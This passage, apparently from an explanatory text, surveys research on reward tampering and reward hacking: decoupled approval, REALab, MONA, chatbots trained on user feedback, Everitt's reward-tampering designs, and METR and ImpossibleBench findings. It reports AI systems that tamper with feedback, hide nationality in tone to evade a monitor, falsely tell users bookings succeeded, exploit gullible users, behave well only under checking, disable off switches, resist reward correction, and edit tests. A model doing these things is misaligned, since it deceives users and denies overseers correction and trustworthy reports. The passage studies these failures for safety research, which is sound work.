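4. The overseer says how much they approve of k in state s. The system receives this rating, including any distortion that a has caused.
5. Training makes k more or less likely in state s, depending on the rating. It does not use the rating to adjust the probability of a.

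If k were always the same as a, this would be ordinary training on approval.

#### Why the distortion cancels

Let π(k|s) be the probability that the policy gives to k, δ(s, k) the overseer's true approval, and c the distortion caused by the executed action. Suppose that c is simply added to the rating, whichever query the overseer is answering. A policy gradient method then changes the system's parameters in proportion to

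(δ(s, k) + c) ∇ log π(k|s)

The term ∇ log π(k|s) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make k more likely. Because the system draws a and k independently, c is independent of k once we fix the state and the policy. The average update is therefore

E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k|s)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(k|s)]

The last factor is zero:

E[∇ log π(k|s)] = Σ π(k|s) ∇ log π(k|s) = Σ ∇π(k|s) = ∇ Σ π(k|s) = ∇1 = 0

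The probabilities of all possible queries add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. Only the true approval therefore affects the average update, however large the distortion is.

Uesato and colleagues give an example with two actions, which we can call working and tampering. The overseer's true approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but executing tampering adds 10 to whatever rating comes back. Suppose the policy currently tampers 10% of the time, and a single parameter controls this probability. The "push" in the table is the change in the parameter per unit of approval, with positive numbers favouring tampering.

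| Executed action | Query | Probability | Rating received | Push | Contribution to the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 0.81 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.081 |
| Work | Tamper | 0.09 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 0.09 | 11 | −0.1 | −0.099 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 0.01 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.090 |

The average update is −0.09, so training makes tampering less likely. The extra 10 points contribute −0.09 in the third row and +0.09 in the fourth, so they cancel out. With ordinary approval, where the overseer always rates the executed action, the average update would be +0.81, and the system would quickly learn to tamper.

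#### When the distortion depends on the query

The proof fails if tampering raises the ratings of some queries more than others. Uesato and colleagues call an action "self-aggrandizing" if it raises the observed approval of that same action. For example, an assistant might send its user an essay arguing that assistants should send persuasive essays, which could lead the user to rate sending it more highly.

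Suppose that tampering adds 10 to the rating only when the query is also about tampering. A query about tampering then gets an average rating of 10p, where p is the probability that the policy tampers, while a query about working still gets 1. The average update is p(1 − p)(10p − 1), so tampering becomes rarer if p starts below 10% and more common if it starts above 10%. For example, the update is about −0.02 at p = 5% and +0.16 at p = 20%. Uesato and colleagues similarly suspect that the method could still work with distortions of this kind as long as self-aggrandizing actions remain rare enough throughout training.

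We would miss this problem if we applied the graphical test with the query as the decision. The query does not affect the executed action or the state that follows, so neither lies on a path from the query to the rating. Tampering can still spread because each update changes the policy that chooses the next executed action.

A similar problem arose in a Q-learning version of the method, even though the distortion did not depend on the query. When the current policy favours tampering, both the executed action and the query are more likely to be tampering. Across training, high distorted ratings therefore tend to coincide with queries about tampering. Uesato and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to updates from queries that the policy rarely makes.

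In tests on the two-action example, starting from random initial estimates, the agent preferred working on more than 80% of steps in 98 of 100 runs with the correction. It did so in 15 runs without the correction and in none with ordinary approval. The versions with and without the correction used the same feedback but produced different results, so, as with on-policy distillation, the objective alone did not determine which behaviour training favoured.

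### The REALab experiments

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) presents a simulated 3D world in which a system can physically interfere with its own feedback. Most simulators deliver rewards through a channel that the system cannot touch. REALab instead stores each reward or rating as the distance between two blocks on the floor, so a system can change the number it receives by pushing a block. Moving one block distorts only the next reading, while moving the other distorts all later readings too.

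Uesato and colleagues used a task in which small apples are worth 1 point each and a large apple is worth 10. The large apple is behind a door that opens when the system stands on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best strategy is to collect the small apples first.

The approval ratings came from a network that the researchers had trained on the true rewards, without any possibility of interference. The ratings reflected which actions were good for collecting apples but did not penalise tampering. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the reading was ever off by more than 10. They averaged the results over two training runs, with 5,000 episodes for each measurement.

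| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards, no interference possible | 6% | 14.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The system trained by ordinary reinforcement learning went to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples. The systems trained on ordinary approval mostly collected apples but moved a block if they were next to one. The diagrams predict this, since training gave these systems no credit for reaching a place where they could tamper later. Decoupling also removed the reward for tampering on the spot. The 6% in the first row is a baseline for accidental disturbance, because the system in that row gained nothing by moving the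 blocks.

Another experiment used ordinary reinforcement learning with a detector that penalised tampering and ended the episode. The system learned to move both blocks a little at a time and tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes.

In a further test on 1,000 small, randomly generated decision problems, decoupled approval reached at least 80% of the overseer's own score in every problem, while ordinary approval did so in 35% of them.

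These experiments, now six years old, used small networks and an overseer with accurate ratings for every possible action. A human overseer would find decoupled approval harder to give than ordinary approval, because they would have to imagine the effects of actions the system never took.

### MONA

Recall that MONA, Farquhar and colleagues' method, replaces later rewards with an overseer's estimate of how useful an action will be. In symbols, ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step i to maximise

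r_i + γ r_(i+1) + γ² r_(i+2) + …

where r_i is the reward at step i and γ is the discount factor. MONA maximises

r_i + A_i

where A_i is the overseer's estimate. The system can still learn to carry out long plans, but only if the overseer can see at each step why the action is a good idea.

The aim is to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means scoring highly in a way the designers would not want. Farquhar and colleagues call it multi-step if it takes at least two actions, none of which would be enough alone.

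Suppose a system can begin a task with an honest step or with a set-up step that makes later cheating easier. The overseer sees little point in the set-up step and gives it an approval of 0.2, while the honest step gets 0.8. The later reward is 3 after the set-up step and 1 after the honest step.

| First step | Approval | Later reward | Ordinary total (γ = 1) | MONA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
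| Set-up | 0.2 | 3 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Honest | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the set-up step even though the overseer's approval is part of the reward. If we keep the set-up step but replace the later state with the one the honest step would have led to, the total reward falls from 3.2 to 1.2, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the later state. MONA favours the honest step because the overseer finds it more useful than the set-up step, even if they do not recognise the set-up step as cheating.

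The advantage disappears if the later reward gets enough weight. Ordinary reinforcement learning favors the set-up step whenever γ is above 0.3. Approval-based training does the same if the overseer waits for the results and adds more than 30% of the later reward to their approval. MONA would also fail if the system could attach an explanation that raised the approval of the set-up step from 0.2 to 0.9.

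#### Writing tests and code

In the first of three test environments, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the program depended on how many of the tests it passed.

Both training methods used the same rewards. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the program also reinforced the choice of tests, and after about 500 training steps the model was writing trivial tests. When asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Later it settled on programs that always returned one fixed value.

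The model trained with MONA scored lower on the training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times.

#### Loan decisions

In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. In these artificial applications, the applicant's cash flow predicted the "correct" decision 70% of the time, while nationality predicted it every time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

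The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning beat this limit while almost never triggering the monitor. It described English applicants' finances more negatively than Welsh applicants', then based its decision on the tone of the summary. Changing only the nationality in the applications sharply reduced its performance. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and the same change had little effect on its performance.

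The monitor was not the reason for the hidden code. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still conveyed nationality through tone. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

#### Blocking the camera

The third environment is a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The designers want the system to push one box into the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects this. The system gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes in, so it can get more by first blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes in.

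The approval was the expected score of a policy that does the task as intended. MONA learned to push in a single box, whereas training that took enough later rewards into account learned to block the camera. Even when training started from a policy that always blocked the camera, MONA unlearned the behaviour. When the researchers added a lot of random noise to the approval, MONA often failed at the task, and training had to take rewards several steps ahead into account to succeed. With some of these longer horizons, the system did the task well without learning to cheat.

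#### Outcomes that return through the approval

Farquhar and colleagues also tested approval that depends on results. In the loan task, they gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, which made the decision, and they used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. The model trained with MONA then learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, which influenced the frozen model's decisions. This form of approval had restored a path in the objective diagram from the summary through the decision to the score.

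An overseer can partly restore this path without observing the results, for example by asking a prediction market how well the task will turn out. The traders may notice that a summary contains a hidden clue and correctly predict a high reward, but not mention that the clue is undesirable. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing what was wrong with it.

Farquhar and colleagues expect it will often be best for the overseer to judge an action before seeing what the system does next, by predicting how useful the action will be if the system carries on with the task. A stricter overseer would approve only of actions that would help them finish the task themselves. Although this would be safer, the system could not use plans that the overseer understands but could not carry out.

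#### What MONA costs

MONA can miss excellent strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a mistake and later considered it brilliant, so an overseer would probably not have approved of it in advance. Unexpected strategies are an advantage in Go, where the rules define winning exactly, but they can be dangerous when the reward only approximates what people want.

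However, MONA can do more than copy people. If the approval accurately measures how well an expert would do after each action, a policy that maximises the MONA objective will do at least as well as the expert. If the approval instead measures how well the best possible policy would do, MONA finds an optimal policy. Both results assume perfect optimisation, and the second also requires an overseer who already knows the value of every position.

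The method also doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers. Developers therefore have to keep each step small enough to evaluate, and it is unclear how small that would be for a very capable system. A system could also cheat over several steps by accident, if the first step earned high approval for other reasons.

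Farquhar and colleagues thought developers could usually detect and correct reward hacking in the systems of 2025, so they did not recommend MONA for those systems. But they warned against using ordinary reinforcement learning to train a model against a weak monitor, because the model may learn to evade the monitor instead of behaving better. They compared this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves resistant bacteria alive.

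#### Replacing the perfect overseer

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined the released data for a neural network version of the camera task. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced cheating in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. MONA produced no cheating and the intended behaviour in 99.9% of cases. This confirms the published contrast from the original data, without independently repeating the training.

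Heath then replaced the perfect approval signal with simple classifiers trained to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to cheating. The best of these runs had no cheating, but produced the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. It used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. A system that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to cheat, so the lack of cheating may reflect weak training more than good oversight.

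### Training on user feedback

MONA has no effect on a system that does all its persuading in one step. Chatbot developers often train on ratings of single responses, which already removes the path through later states. The path through the rater's beliefs remains, and matters more when the raters are the users.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. The conversations lasted only one or two turns and covered four kinds of situation:

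- In therapy conversations, users described harmful urges, such as a temptation to use drugs, and gave high ratings for encouragement.
- In booking conversations, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Users could not see this and gave low ratings if the chatbot mentioned it.
- In advice conversations, users asked whether to try something harmful. Their later ratings depended partly on whether they did it and enjoyed it.
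- In political conversations, users gave high ratings to chatbots that agreed with them.

The chatbot had already been through safety training and behaved well in most of these situations at first. Within a few rounds of training on the ratings, it was encouraging drug use and violence, agreeing with extreme political views, and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed in similar ways.

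The booking case matches the approval diagram closely. The chatbot's message affects whether the user believes they have a ticket, and that belief affects the rating. If the user still knew that the booking had failed, the false message would not earn the higher rating. The advice case also has a path through outcomes, because the user's experience of the harmful activity affects the rating.

#### Targeting the users who can be influenced

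In the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues then had only some users reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot could see background information suggesting whether each user was gullible or independent. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it to them while responding appropriately to almost everyone else. It learned to do this even when the background did not openly describe these users as gullible.

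This follows from how an optimal policy uses its information links. A policy that observes the user's background can respond differently to different users, so it can exploit 2% of them without losing good ratings from the other 98%. An evaluation based on average behaviour could easily miss the problem. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between the original chatbot and the one trained with 2% exploitable users.

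#### Attempts to prevent it

Mixing ordinary safety data into training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when that data made up 75% of the total. It did improve the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, which could make developers think the problem was solved.

The researchers also used a stronger language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot found another way to influence users. Filtering stopped it from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to discourage users from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in bad weather. The filter removed false claims more reliably than subtle discouragement, so training still rewarded the discouragement.

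Asking the chatbot to write out its reasoning before responding did not restore its earlier behaviour either. In that reasoning, it usually justified the harmful response as good for the user, although Williams and colleagues caution that such text may not reflect how a model reaches its response.

#### How far the results apply

The study used only simulated users, and the researchers acknowledge that some of their reactions were unrealistic, especially in the advice conversations. The main result requires only a small minority of users to reward harmful responses, which is more plausible than most users doing so. The researchers also cite a concurrent 2024 study by Wen and co-authors, in which training on human feedback led language models to mislead real human evaluators about the correctness of answers and programs.

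Paid raters are probably harder to exploit than users, because the model usually has no information about the particular person who will rate its response. It can learn tricks that work on raters in general, but it can't tailor them to one person's weaknesses. A chatbot with a record of its user's earlier conversations can tailor its tricks to that user, and the same record helps it give them better answers.

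## Designs against reward tampering

Decoupled approval protects the training signal by asking the overseer about a different action from the one the system took. A system that plans ahead may still gain by changing the program that will compute its later rewards. Reward tampering means raising the observed reward by influencing the process that produces it. For example, some versions of a Super Mario game have a bug that lets players run any code they like by making a certain sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score.

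In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021, first released in 2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues work out which ways of planning give an agent a reason to tamper. They look for designs that remove the incentive, because they expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most attempts to isolate or encrypt the reward process.

### A reward function that the agent can change

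Most models of reinforcement learning treat the reward function as fixed. Everitt and colleagues make it a variable and distinguish two versions. The implemented reward function is the program that computes the reward at a given step, and the intended reward function is what the designers actually want. If S_t is the state at step t, Θ_t the settings of the implemented function and Θ_* the intended settings, then

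observed reward = R(S_t; Θ_t)

intended reward = R(S_t; Θ_*)

The first two steps look like this.

| Variable | Kind of node | Arrows into it come from |
|---|---|---|
| Intended reward function | Chance | Nothing in the diagram |
| First reward function | Chance | Intended reward function |
| First state | Chance | Nothing in the diagram |
| First action | Decision | First state, first reward function |
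| Second state | Chance | First state, first action |
| Second reward function | Chance | First reward function, intended reward function, first state, first action |
| Second reward | Utility | Second state, second reward function |

The first action can affect the second reward through the second state or through the second reward function. The designers want the agent to affect it only through the state. But the second reward function also passes the graphical test, so a standard agent may have an instrumental control incentive on it.

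#### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid containing rocks, diamonds and a goal area. The agent moves objects by walking into them, and the designers want diamonds in the goal area. At every step the reward is

Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

Each setting is either +1 or −1, and both start out wrong, with rocks at +1 and diamonds at −1. Two tiles flip the settings when the agent stands on them. A third tile represents the user, and stepping on it sets diamonds to +1 and rocks to −1, as intended. The designers assume that the agent will not avoid the user or step on the settings tiles. The agent tampers if it influences the reward function by doing either.

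Suppose there are one diamond and two rocks, and the goal area has room for all three. A standard agent changes the diamond setting from −1 to +1 and pushes everything in, earning 3 per step. The intended reward function would give 1 − 2 = −1. If we leave the objects where they are but restore the settings the agent would have had without visiting the tile, the reward falls to −1 + 2 = 1, so the agent has an incentive to control the settings.

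Flipping a setting counts as tampering only if some tiles are treated as part of the reward function. In an ordinary model of the grid, without that distinction, it would be just another way to score.

### Judging the future by the current reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an agent able to rewrite its own code should score all the future states it predicts with its current reward function. When planning at step k, it adds up R(S_t; Θ_k) instead of R(S_t; Θ_t). Its actions cannot change Θ_k, which is already set when it acts. In the grid, flipping the diamond setting would no longer help, because the plan would still count each diamond as −1.

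However, if the reward function changes, the agent will plan with the new one from then on. It might push rocks into the goal area for a while and then push them out again. Researchers call this time inconsistency, and an agent can handle it in two ways.

#### Planning for the change

The agent can predict that its later actions will follow its later reward function. The diagram then treats each step as a separate decision-maker with its own score. It contains the path

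first action → second reward function → second action → third state → score under the first reward function

In the grid, the agent predicts that if it steps on the user's tile, it will later push in the diamond and leave the rocks out, which earns −1 per step under its current reward function. If it goes around the user, it will push in both rocks and earn 2 per step. It therefore avoids the user, leaves the settings unchanged and gathers rocks.

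Everitt and colleagues show that, under three assumptions explained below, the only instrumental goal such an agent may have for its reward function is to preserve it. An agent with this goal protects its reward function from accidents, but also from correction if the function is bad.

#### Ignoring the change

The other version plans as if it would choose all its later actions using its current reward function, even though it won't if the function changes. In the diagram of this objective, no directed path leads from a later reward function to a reward, so the agent has no instrumental goal to change or keep its reward function.

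In the grid, this agent expects to push in two rocks whether or not it meets the user, so going around the user would only waste time. The user's tile is directly below the starting point and a wall is to the right, so the agent steps on the tile on its way to the rocks. This corrects the settings, and the agent then gathers diamonds, as the designers wanted.

The agent doesn't look for the correction, though. If the user's tile were out of the way, the agent would have no reason to go there and would gather rocks.

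Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two versions depends on whether it is more important to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. The version that ignores changes is also simpler to program, because the agent doesn't need to predict its future reward functions.

### The three assumptions

These results depend on arrows that the diagrams leave out. The table shows what can go wrong if each assumption is false.

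| Assumption | Meaning | Failure if it is false | Version that needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | The implemented reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions | The agent may change its function to convince others that it will cooperate | Both |
| Uninformative | The reward function reveals nothing about how the world will develop | The agent may change its function because the user's reaction could reveal something useful | Planning for the change |
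| State-based | The reward for a step depends on the state at that step, not on the reward function in force then | The agent may change its function because the current one gives points for doing so | Both |

The version that ignores changes doesn't need the uninformative assumption, because it plans as if it will never see its later reward functions.

The state-based assumption fails in a variant of the grid where the initial function also gives 5 points at every step when the diamond setting is +1. The agent then has a reason to step on the settings tile even if it judges the future by its current function, because that function rewards the setting itself.

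Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that many real systems won't fully satisfy these assumptions. For example, people might read an AI system's reward code and treat the system differently as a result, which would violate the assumption that the code is private.

### Learning the intended reward function

An agent that ignores changes to its objective doesn't prepare for corrections. Everitt and colleagues also examine designs in which the agent expects to learn more about its objective but can't choose what it will learn. Armstrong and co-authors call such learning processes uninfluenceable.

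In one of these designs, direct learning, the agent's score depends on the intended reward function itself, R(S_t; Θ_*). The agent can't observe Θ_*, so it estimates Θ_* from data the user provides. No action can change what the user intended at the start, so no arrow leads from the actions to Θ_*. The data can affect the score only by changing what the agent does later.

The claim for this design is that the agent's only instrumental goal for the user's data is to make it more informative about the intended reward function. It requires adapted versions of the same three assumptions:

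- The data must be private, so it affects the world only through the agent. If other people act on it too, the agent may shape it to influence them.
- The intended function must not affect how the world develops. If it does, the agent may seek the user's data to predict events as well as to learn its task.
- The rewards must not depend on the data itself. If they do, the agent may gain by producing favourable data.

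In the grid, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. Suppose it initially thinks the user is equally likely to want diamonds or rocks. Without more information, pushing in both rocks has an expected value of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, and pushing in the diamond is also worth 0. If it asks the user first, it can expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 per step.

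Programmers could easily lose this benefit by mistake. Everitt and colleagues warn against scoring every plan with the agent's best guess from the data so far. In this example every plan would score 0, so the agent would have no reason to visit the user. To avoid this, the agent has to account for what it would learn along the way when it scores each plan.

Direct learning has two other weaknesses. The agent's incentive to gather information may lead it to use harmful methods, such as forcefully interrogating the user. The agent also needs a model of how the user's data relates to the user's intentions. The designers must supply this model because the agent never observes the intentions and so can't learn it from experience. If they wrongly specify that the user's corrections are random, the agent will ignore the corrections and its estimate will stay at 50%. If the model assumes that the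 user acts fairly rationally, the agent will also misinterpret data that it has corrupted.

### The reward function that a safe policy would have produced

With the counterfactual design, the designers do not have to specify that model. They choose a fixed policy they consider safe, and the agent optimises the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed that policy from the start. Everitt and colleagues represent this with a twin diagram like the one for the counterfactual oracle. The score combines the actual state with the reward function from the counterfactual copy, so the actual reward function has no direct arrow to the score.

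To evaluate a plan, the agent does the following:

1. It predicts the states, actions and reward functions that would follow.
2. From these, it infers what the user intends.
3. It works out which reward functions the user would have ended up with under the safe policy.
4. It scores the predicted states with those reward functions.

If the private, uninformative and state-based assumptions hold, the agent's only instrumental goal for the actual reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. The failures in the table above apply here too. For example, an agent whose reward function isn't private may still change it to influence people who can see it.

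In the grid, suppose the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that the function would reward diamonds under that policy, so it gathers diamonds. But if the designers had chosen standing still as the safe policy, the user would never have corrected the settings, and the agent would gather rocks.

The agent may also ignore a real correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the safe policy. For example, the user might change the reward function because the agent broke something. If the safe policy wouldn't have broken it, the agent would ignore the change.

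Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the designs. An agent could learn its objective through an uninfluenceable process while ignoring future changes to that process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function, and the agent has no reason to resist.

The following table compares the agents in the grid with one diamond and two rocks, once they have finished moving things.

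| Agent | What it does | Score per step by its own objective | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Flips the diamond setting, gathers everything | 3 | −1 |
| Current function, plans for change | Avoids the user, gathers rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Current function, ignores change | Passes the user, gathers the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Direct learning | Visits the user, gathers the diamond | 1 | 1 |
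| Counterfactual, with the user-visiting safe policy | Gathers the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The agent that preserves its reward function never tampers for extra points, but it does worse by the designers' standard than the agent that tampers.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes agents, including a counterfactual oracle, that plan in an altered model of the world. In one design, people can improve the reward function through an input terminal, and planning with the altered model suppresses the agent's incentive to manipulate this process.

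### Tampering with the reward function's inputs

An agent can leave the reward function alone and feed it false information instead. A self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have reached its destination, and stop driving. Everitt and colleagues model this with an observation, O_t, that depends on the state and on settings that describe how the sensors work. The path is

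first action → sensor settings → observation → reward

In a second version of the grid, the agent and the reward function both receive an observation of only the four tiles above and to the right of the agent. The reward depends on how many diamonds this observation shows in the goal area. Stepping on a special tile covers one of the observed tiles with an image of a diamond, which then moves with the agent, like a picture taped to a camera lens. A standard agent earns the most by covering all four tiles with fake diamonds and going to the goal area.

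The pictures also block the agent's own view, which gives it some reason not to use them. If the reward function had a separate camera, the agent could block that camera without losing its own view, so the incentive to tamper would be stronger.

#### Rewards that depend on the whole history

One solution is a reward function that takes every observation and action so far as input, so it can check whether the agent has followed a particular policy. If a deterministic policy reliably does the task, then some reward function rewards the agent only for following that policy. In the grid, it would reward the agent only for moving up once, moving right once and then stopping.

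Everitt and colleagues consider this impractical, because anyone who knew the right policy could usually just program it. It also doesn't prevent the agent from changing the reward function, because the original function can't punish the agent after a new one has replaced it.

#### Rewards that depend on the agent's beliefs

Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that the reward function should depend on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. In the grid, the agent sees the real diamonds before it can cover anything. It has to keep track of where they are to predict what it will see if the pictures later come off, so a reward based on its beliefs can still count the real diamonds.

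The reward function has to interpret those beliefs correctly. Suppose the agent represents 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2 as (0.9, 0.1). After retraining, it might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), and the old reward function would then reward the opposite behaviour. An agent that plans for such changes may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model, but one that ignores them has no instrumental goal to influence the model if the reward function is fixed and the model is private.

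An agent could still score well without doing the task by reaching beliefs to which the reward function wrongly gives high reward. The observations must also eventually show whether the task is complete, because otherwise the beliefs won't contain that information.

### Which learning algorithms ignore changes

The analysis covers online reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns while acting in the world where its rewards are computed. Everitt and colleagues expect many of their results to carry over in some form to systems that collect data and learn in separate phases, but they don't work this out. They address only whether the training objective rewards the right behaviour (outer alignment), not whether the trained model would pursue that objective.

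Designers still need a learning algorithm that optimises the objective they have chosen. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, by Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt, studies the related question of how agents learn when something overrides their actions, for example when a supervisor presses an off switch.

Q-learning ignores the overrides. It updates its estimate for action a in state s towards

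reward + γ × (highest estimate for any action in the next state)

The highest estimate assumes that the agent will be free to take its best action next, even if a supervisor always prevents this. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, instead uses the estimate for one particular next action. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two versions. Virtual Sarsa draws that action from the agent's own policy, so it also ignores overrides. Empirical Sarsa uses the action actually taken, so it accounts for future overrides but not for an override of the current action. Evolution strategies, which search for policies with the highest total reward, account for both kinds of override.

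The algorithms were tested in an environment where the agent chooses to do a task in simulation or in reality. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward function earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points.

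| Algorithm | Task it chooses | Action in simulation | Action in reality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 3 |

Each algorithm's policy was the same in all 100 training runs. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaves well only when the supervisor is checking. Langlois and Everitt suggest that the low-scoring Q-learning agent may be preferable, because it makes the flaw in the reward function obvious.

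It isn't always good for a learning algorithm to ignore overrides of the agent's actions. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left an off switch alone, but in another environment they drank whisky that made their later actions partly random. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. Designers can sometimes avoid both problems by treating an effect such as drunkenness as part of the environment, so that Q-learning takes it into account.

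Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may also naturally ignore changes to its reward function, while some variants of Sarsa may plan for them. Langlois and Everitt's proofs cover agents that store a separate estimate for each combination of state and action and try every combination endlessly, which large neural networks cannot do.

### A practical test with learned rewards

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turned the idea of judging the future by current values into a method for neural networks. The agent first learns a model of its reward from data without any cheating. When it later receives a reward that the model didn't predict, it does the following:

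1. It trains two temporary copies of itself, one with the new experience and one without.
2. It predicts how each copy would behave.
3. It scores both with its current reward model and estimates of future value.
4. It keeps the experience only if learning from it would not lower the score.

Their version of rocks and diamonds has a switch that raises the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. The ordinary learner exploited the change. The new method rejected experiences that favoured pushing rocks and performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. It achieved similar results in three other grid environments and three simulated robot tasks, with 10 runs each. On the robot tasks, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

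A simpler approach, which freezes the reward model after the initial training, did as well as training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. It failed where the frozen model contained errors.

An agent using this method predicts how an update would change its behaviour and rejects updates that its current values disfavour, so it resembles the agent that preserves its reward function. In the original grid, where the first reward function is wrong, it would probably reject the user's correction. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly calibrated starting point can lock in bad preferences.

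Input tampering was also harder to prevent. In one environment, a bucket makes every tile look like a watered tomato. The method avoided the bucket only when the researchers gave it a model of the world that tracked which tomatoes were really watered.

### Language models that alter their own tests

Language models that write code often have access to the tests that score them. These tests correspond to the reward function in the diagram, and editing them is like stepping on the settings tile.

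*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes several cases. In one, OpenAI's o3 used the path through the reward function by replacing the program that judged its answers with one that always returned a perfect score. In another, o3 had to write fast code for a graphics chip and disabled the step that let the timer measure how long the chip took. This was closer to input tampering, because the scoring code remained in place but received a false time.

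An earlier version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on METR's general set of software tasks, but in every run on one AI research task. These figures include cheating other than reward tampering, such as copying a stored answer. Cheating was over 43 times more common on the research tasks, perhaps because the model could read the whole scoring function in those tasks. When METR asked o3 whether one of its cheating plans matched the user's intentions, it answered "no" all 10 times.

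METR points out that the models receive no training reward for their scores in these evaluations, so the cheating is evidence of what they learned earlier. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives more direct evidence by reproducing reasoning that OpenAI models wrote during training, including a plan to make a verification function always return true.

#### Impossible programming tasks

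In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models cheat when they can't succeed honestly. They changed the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. They told the models to follow the instructions, not to edit the tests, and to stop and report faulty tests.

On SWE-bench tasks, which come from real software projects, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when researchers changed one expected result. When they added tests that contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 50%. On simpler, single-file problems with one changed result, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time.

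The models cheated through different causal paths. On the contradictory tests, more than 79% of the successful cheating by Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was mainly done by editing the tests, which is the path through the reward function. GPT-5 and o3 also edited tests, but often used other methods, such as writing programs that recognised a test and returned the expected answer. Such a program exploits a weakness in the reward function without changing it, so the designs in this section would not remove the incentive to write one.

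Zhong and colleagues tried a defence that closely resembles judging the future by the current reward function. They made the tests read-only and restored any edited tests before scoring. This kept honest performance high and was particularly effective for Claude Opus 4.1, but it didn't stop other kinds of cheating. Hiding the tests cut cheating to almost zero, but the models did worse on the original tasks.

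Letting a model stop and ask for human help also cut cheating on the contradictory tests from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

#### Lower rates and other paths

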